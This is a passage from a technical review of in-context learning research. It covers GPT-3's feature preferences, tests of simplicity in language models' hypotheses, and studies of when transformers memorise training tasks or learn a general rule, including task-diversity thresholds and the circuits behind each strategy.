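In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) made GPT-3 models choose between features of real text. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on either the opinion or the subject. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed which of the two it was using. Each prompt had 16 examples, and each pair of features had 1,200 such conflicting test cases.

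The original GPT-3 and a version trained further to follow instructions both strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". They differed on tasks with pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the type of text (government documents or fiction) predicted the label equally well in the examples, the original model followed the type of text in 88% of the cases where the two features pointed to different labels, and the instruction-trained model did so in 29%. When the alternative was word overlap between the sentences, the figures were 70% and 39%. Neither model had a clear preference on toxic comments.

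The preference for sentiment may be consistent with a simplicity bias, because a model that already represents sentiment may need very little extra description for the rule "label by sentiment". The preference looks like the opposite of a simplicity bias when simplicity is measured by program length, since a few characters of Python can check whether a review ends with an exclamation mark, while recognising a positive opinion takes a much longer program. Reviews with ratings are also common on the internet, so the model has probably seen this task many times.

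These two explanations overlap because a prior can be rewritten as a code in which probable hypotheses have short descriptions. If sentiment tasks are common in training, they are also "simple" for the trained model in this sense. The difference between the two GPT-3 models suggests that training matters a lot, since a preference built into all transformers should have affected both. Si and colleagues reached no conclusion about how the preferences arise from pretraining.

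Strong preferences can also persist despite direct evidence against them. The researchers changed half of the 16 examples so that only the alternative feature predicted their labels. On average, this raised the instruction-trained model's use of the alternative feature from 30.5% to about 52%. A learning method that allowed no exceptions to a rule would have ruled out the preferred feature after a single such example. Adding a short explanation to each example worked better, raising the figure to about 64%.

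### Tests on newer language models

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to state their hypotheses, rather than inferring the hypotheses from the models' predictions. Each problem described an invented world with categories arranged in a tree, left out some facts, and listed observations that the missing facts would explain. Suppose we know that rats and squirrels are rodents, and observe that several individual rats and squirrels are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains these observations. So do "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together, but that takes two hypotheses instead of one.

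An answer was weakly correct if it explained every observation and strongly correct if it also matched the simplest explanation. On the easiest problems, with one missing fact and a shallow tree, all the models scored above 80% on both measures. Accuracy fell sharply on problems with several missing facts and deeper trees. At the greatest depth, every model in the main comparison explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but hardly any answers gave the simplest explanation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the newer GPT-5.4 did better than an older open model, but they too were weakly correct more often than strongly correct.

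Common errors included reversing a rule ("all mammals are cats"), adding unnecessary hypotheses and repeating an observation as its own explanation. Giving the models eight solved problems of the same difficulty helped on deeper trees, while eight easy ones made no significant difference. Sun and Saparov's results show that a fluent explanation can be needlessly complicated, but not that the models would use the complicated rule to make predictions. Testing that would require asking about a case where the simple and complicated explanations lead to different predictions, such as a new kind of rodent.

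A model might also copy the answer from the most similar example, without using any general rule. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, compared this strategy with the predictions of Qwen-3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, gave the models up to 49 input-output pairs as text, and asked for the output at a new input. The models' errors were well below those expected from copying the nearest example, and generally close to those of Gaussian process regression with the correct prior.

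This rules out only the crudest use of similarity. Gaussian process regression also relies on similarity, since it predicts a weighted combination of the known outputs, with weights that depend on how close the inputs are. A model could match it without selecting a formula.

Akata and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions favour smooth functions, a form of simplicity bias. They calculated how probable the predictions were under several Gaussian processes, ranging from very smooth to very jagged. The jagged ones fitted best, even when the true functions were smooth, but much of this was due to the way fit was measured. A jagged process makes less certain predictions, so it gives a reasonable probability to a wider range of answers, and even predictions from a smooth Gaussian process appeared jagged on this test. After a correction, smoother processes fitted better in some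 cases, although the models' predictions still seemed to favour functions that vary over short distances.

Fine-tuning on smooth functions made the models' predictions much more consistent with a smooth process. As with the Markov chains and the GPT-3 models, the preference depended on the training data.

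## When does a sequence model recall its training tasks instead of inferring a general rule?

An ideal next-token predictor reproduces the mixture of tasks in its pretraining distribution. If that mixture contains a limited number of tasks, the ideal model treats every new sequence as coming from one of them, even when the sequence comes from a task outside the mixture. Real transformers often depart from this ideal by solving new tasks, but their loss on the training tasks is slightly higher.

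### Two predictors for the same coin flips

Suppose we train a model on sequences from only three coins, which land on 1 with probability 20%, 50% and 80%. The memorising predictor is the Bayesian mixture of these three coins, so it treats every new sequence as coming from one of them. The generalising predictor allows for any bias, so it uses Laplace's rule and gives the next flip a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, where k is the number of 1s in the first n flips.

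Both predictors now receive the same ten flips, nine of which are 1s. This sequence has a probability of about 0.027 under the 80% coin, 0.001 under the fair coin and almost zero under the 20% coin. The memorising predictor therefore assigns a 96% probability to the 80% coin, and gives the next flip a 79% chance of being a 1. Laplace's rule gives 10/12, or 83%.

| Flips so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
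|---|---|---|
| 9 ones in 10 | 79% | 83% |
| 80 ones in 100 | 80% | 79% |
| 95 ones in 100 | 80% | 94% |

The memorising predictor does better if the flips come from the 80% coin, although its advantage is small after 100 flips. If the flips come from a new coin with a 95% chance of landing on 1, the memorising predictor will never put the chance of a 1 above 80%, however many flips it sees.

The memorising predictor also needs less context on familiar tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calculates the difference for sequences of symbols drawn independently from one of D fixed distributions. The context needed to recognise which distribution is in use grows only with log D. Estimating a new distribution over K symbols leaves an extra loss of about (K − 1)/(2t) nats after t symbols (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which shrinks much more slowly than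 the extra loss from recognising a familiar distribution.

### The task-diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which predictor transformers learn. Each task was a list of eight weights, and the model had to predict a noisy weighted sum of eight inputs from up to 16 examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a bell curve and generated fresh examples from them throughout training. Here the memorising predictor averages the weight lists in the training set, with lists that fit the examples better counting for more. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples with a penalty on large weights and is optimal for tasks drawn from the whole bell curve.

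Raventós and colleagues found that with up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. The researchers then kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences. The extra sequences generally brought the transformer closer to the memorising predictor when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but closer to ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. The researchers call the point between these numbers the task-diversity threshold.

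The transformer did better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, even when the researchers blurred each task in the predictor by the amount that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the transformer was not just storing its training tasks imprecisely. The threshold also only roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of inputs, although covering the range of possible tasks would take exponentially more training tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold.

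Theorists have found a similar transition in linear transformers, which are simple enough to solve mathematically. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition remains when the training tasks have more structure than independent random weights. But as Cagnetta and Christensen point out, these linear models can't represent the memorising predictor exactly, so they can't generalise at first and memorise later.

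### A competition between strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a formula that uses the number of tasks and the length of training to work out which predictor a transformer follows. They tested it in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks.

| Setting | A task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
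| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of each kind of ball | Infers which training urn the draws came from | Counts each kind of ball and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | A list of weights | Averages the training lists by fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Recalls the labels of similar training items | Copies the labels of similar items in the context |

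To locate a transformer between the two predictors, the researchers measured its distance from each. If d(h, G) is the distance between the model's predictions and the generalising predictor's, d(h, M) the distance to the memorising predictor's and d(G, M) the distance between the two, the relative distance is

½ × (1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)).

The relative distance is 0 for a model that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor. In the last row of the coin table, for example, the generalising predictor gives 94% and the memorising predictor gives 80%. If a model gives 91% and we measure distance in percentage points, its relative distance is ½ × (1 + (3 − 11)/14), or about 0.21. Wurgaft and colleagues measured distance with squared error for regression and a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the other two settings.

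In all three settings, models trained on few tasks were close to the memorising predictor, and models trained on many were close to the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, models generalised early in training and later switched to memorising. Their error on new tasks fell and then rose, an effect called transience.

The formula treats the two predictors as hypotheses and gives each a posterior probability. The model's prediction is then

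σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G,

where M and G are the two predictors' predictions and σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) is the posterior probability of the memorising one. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds η are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ln 2 × (K_M(D)^β − K_G^β).

The first term is the evidence from training. The loss advantage, ΔL, is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would add ΔL to the log odds for each of the N sequences it saw. Networks learn less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γN^(1−α), which they derive from the observation that training loss usually falls as a power of the amount of data.

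The second term comes from the prior, which gives a predictor Q a probability proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is Q's estimated Kolmogorov complexity. The memorising predictor must store every training task, so its complexity K_M grows with D. The generalising predictor stores none, so its complexity K_G does not depend on D.

Suppose, with invented figures, that α is one half, γ is 1, the loss advantage is 0.05 and the complexity term is 10.

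| Training steps | Evidence term | Log odds η | Weight on the memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

Generalisation can disappear late in training because the complexity term is fixed while the evidence keeps growing. With more tasks, the change comes later. If the complexity term doubled to 20, the odds would become even after 160,000 steps instead of 40,000. The loss advantage also shrinks when there are so many tasks that the two predictors nearly agree, which delays the change further.

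### How well does the formula fit?

The researchers fitted α, β and γ separately for each of 72 experimental conditions, each with 11 training runs. They used 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks for fitting and the rest for testing. The formula's predictions matched the transformers' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an average agreement of 0.92 for classification, and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns.

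These scores partly reflect a good choice of predictors, because any mixture of M and G will fit well wherever the two nearly agree. A more demanding test compares the formula's posterior probability with the measured relative distance, which the researchers did not use for fitting. The two correlated at 0.98 or higher in all three settings. Removing any of the three parameters made the results worse.

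The formula also predicts that the time before a model switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues checked this by training on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The time did grow this way, but models trained on the most tasks switched later than predicted. The learning rate fell during these runs. With a constant rate, models often stopped partway between the two predictors.

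Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the idea that models above the task-diversity threshold only ever move towards ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer got closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues would expect, but it approached the memorising predictor even faster. Distance to ridge regression is therefore not enough to tell which way a model is heading. The model had not memorised its tasks by the end of training, so these runs don't show that it eventually would. They also used far fewer tasks than the largest runs of Raventós and colleagues.

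### The circuits behind each predictor

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internals of a two-layer transformer to find out how it carries out each strategy. Every training sequence came from one of a fixed number of ten-state Markov chains, and the model predicted the next state. They compared the model with four predictors.

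| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which states follow which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predicts each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predicts whatever has usually followed the current state |
| Memorising | Recognises the training chain from the frequencies and recalls its transition probabilities | Recognises the training chain from pairs of neighbouring states and recalls its transition probabilities |

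In the right-hand column, the top predictor is best for new chains and the bottom one is best for training chains. Almost all the models began with the simple frequency predictor in the top left. When trained on few chains, they moved on to memorising, first using frequencies and then gradually shifting to pairs. When trained on many chains, they switched abruptly to the generalising predictor that uses pairs.

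To trace the circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed. The generalising predictor in the right-hand column relies on an induction head, a circuit that earlier research had found in large language models. Suppose a sequence ends in A, and earlier in the sequence A was followed twice by B and then once by C. The first attention layer records at each position which state came before it. The second layer finds the positions where that recorded state is A and reads the states there: B, B and C. The model therefore predicts B about two thirds of the time.

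The memorising predictor in the same column uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the whole sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and the circuit combines it with the current state to predict the next one. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a sequence of chain B while the model was reading chain A, the model predicted with B's transition probabilities. This is strong evidence that the vector controls which stored task the model recalls.

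### Two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues found that two numbers of chains separate three kinds of behaviour.

| Number of training chains | What the transformer does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises without first learning the general rule |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | Learns the general rule, then changes to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the general rule |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Whichever circuit predicts better early on influences the output more and so receives larger weight updates, which widens a small lead. Near the threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights either developed an induction head quickly or never did. When the researchers slowed only the induction head's learning,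 the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how steeply the time until memorisation rose with the number of chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains the models memorised, gave about 5,000. If this threshold is real, some models will never lose their general rule, however long they are trained.

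Sequence length affects the competition in two ways. In theory, the time the induction head takes to form grows roughly as N/ln N, where N is the number of states in a training sequence, so going from 256 to 1,024 states makes it take about 3.2 times as long. Experiments with simplified transformers and a basic form of SGD matched this, but more sophisticated training methods did not follow the theory exactly. The delay alone would favour memorising, but longer sequences also reduce the benefit of memorising, because they give the generalising predictor more examples from which to estimate the rule, as in the coin table.

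*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that the strategies can help each other as well as compete. In the experiments, in-context learning could emerge quickly only because it shared parts of its circuits with the strategy that later replaced it, which was slowly developing at the same time. The paper also describes a training set-up in which in-context learning persisted.

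### Is it really simplicity that decides?

In the Markov chain experiments by Deora and colleagues, the model chose between hypotheses within one context. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the preference for simplicity acts during pretraining, on whole strategies for reading a context, so it could explain why a model learns a predictor that isn't optimal for its training tasks. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the mixture of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is approximately Bayesian if the learner has a prior that favours simple strategies and learns inefficiently from its data.

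This claim is more testable than the claim that some suitable prior must exist, because the researchers estimated complexity without using the network. They took the Python code for each predictor, added any stored data such as the proportions in every urn, compressed the result with four standard programs and used the smallest size as the estimate.

The strength of the preference depends on the exponent β, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the transformers' behaviour. Suppose the memorising predictor compresses to 100,000 bits and the generalising one to 1,000. With β = 1, as in Solomonoff's prior, the prior odds against memorising are 2^99,000 to one. With β = 0.3, they are about 2^24 to one. Wurgaft and colleagues found that leaving out β made the penalty far too strong. The fitted β also fell as they widened the networks, which is consistent with the finding that wider networks memorise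 more but doesn't explain it.

The complexity estimate failed in one group of conditions, classification with 16-dimensional items, where the transformers memorised small training sets more readily than the formula predicted. The memorising and generalising predictors had code of about the same size, but copying a label from the context seems to be harder for a transformer than recalling a few items. The researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five in these conditions, which improved the fit. They acknowledge that using program length to estimate what is complex for a transformer is a crucial limitation.

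Experiments by Gibson and colleagues point to the same weakness. Slowing the induction head's learning moved the lower threshold without changing the shortest program for any predictor, so program length alone can't determine the outcome. How quickly gradient descent builds each circuit also matters.

Cagnetta and Christensen avoid estimating program length altogether. In the balls-and-urns setting, they count how many numbers the learner has to estimate from the training data. With 32 kinds of ball and 512 urns, the memorising predictor needs 31 free proportions for each urn, or 15,872 in all. They treat the generalising predictor as one member of a family of linear maps from 32 counts to 32 predictions, which has 32² = 1,024 parameters however many urns there are. If training uses N sequences of T draws from D urns with K kinds of ball, an optimal learner's extra loss from not knowing the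 urns exactly is about

D(K − 1) / 2NT nats.

The generalising predictor therefore becomes available first, and the delay before memorising grows with the number of urns. These predictions, made with no fitted parameters, closely matched the behaviour of trained transformers. The explanation still relies on simplicity, but it measures simplicity by how much data a predictor takes to learn, and so far it covers only this setting.

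*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains the regression results by the order in which a learner picks up patterns. The paper studies kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and, for the kernels used, learns low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones. It shows that keeping only the memorising predictor's terms up to degree three gives approximately ridge regression. The learner passes through this stage on its way to memorising, so the paper considers generalising here a form of underfitting.

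The low-degree terms depend on simple statistics of the training tasks, such as their average and spread, while the higher-degree terms depend on finer details of which tasks the set contains. Turnbull and Simon tested this by choosing training tasks whose higher-order statistics matched those of a bell curve. Transformers trained on these tasks memorised much later, even with the same number of tasks. The number of tasks may therefore matter mainly because a larger random sample resembles the bell curve more closely.

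### From small transformers to language models

Nobody has measured where a large language model falls between these two predictors. To do so, we would have to list the tasks in its training text and describe the wider family they come from. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks or how to measure their diversity. The formula by Wurgaft and colleagues also covers only two strategies, and they tested its detailed predictions only on sequences from the training tasks. A language model may have many strategies between exact recall and a general rule, so we can't tell from GPT-4o's failure at Mastermind which one it was using.

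The evidence about mechanisms applies somewhat better to large language models. Researchers have proposed both induction heads and task vectors as explanations of in-context learning in these models, and Gibson and colleagues found both in their small transformer. But they point out that nobody had yet traced a circuit in a large model that forms and uses task vectors. Finding task vectors in a large model also wouldn't prove that it recalls training tasks, because the stripped-down memorising circuit generalised almost perfectly to new chains when its task vectors were large enough and it was trained on enough different chains.

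Wider transformers memorised more in the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, and more capacity raised the task-diversity threshold for the small transformer of Raventós and colleagues. These small experiments don't show whether larger language models should memorise more, because developers usually train larger models on more text. That text may contain more kinds of task, and greater diversity favours the general rule.
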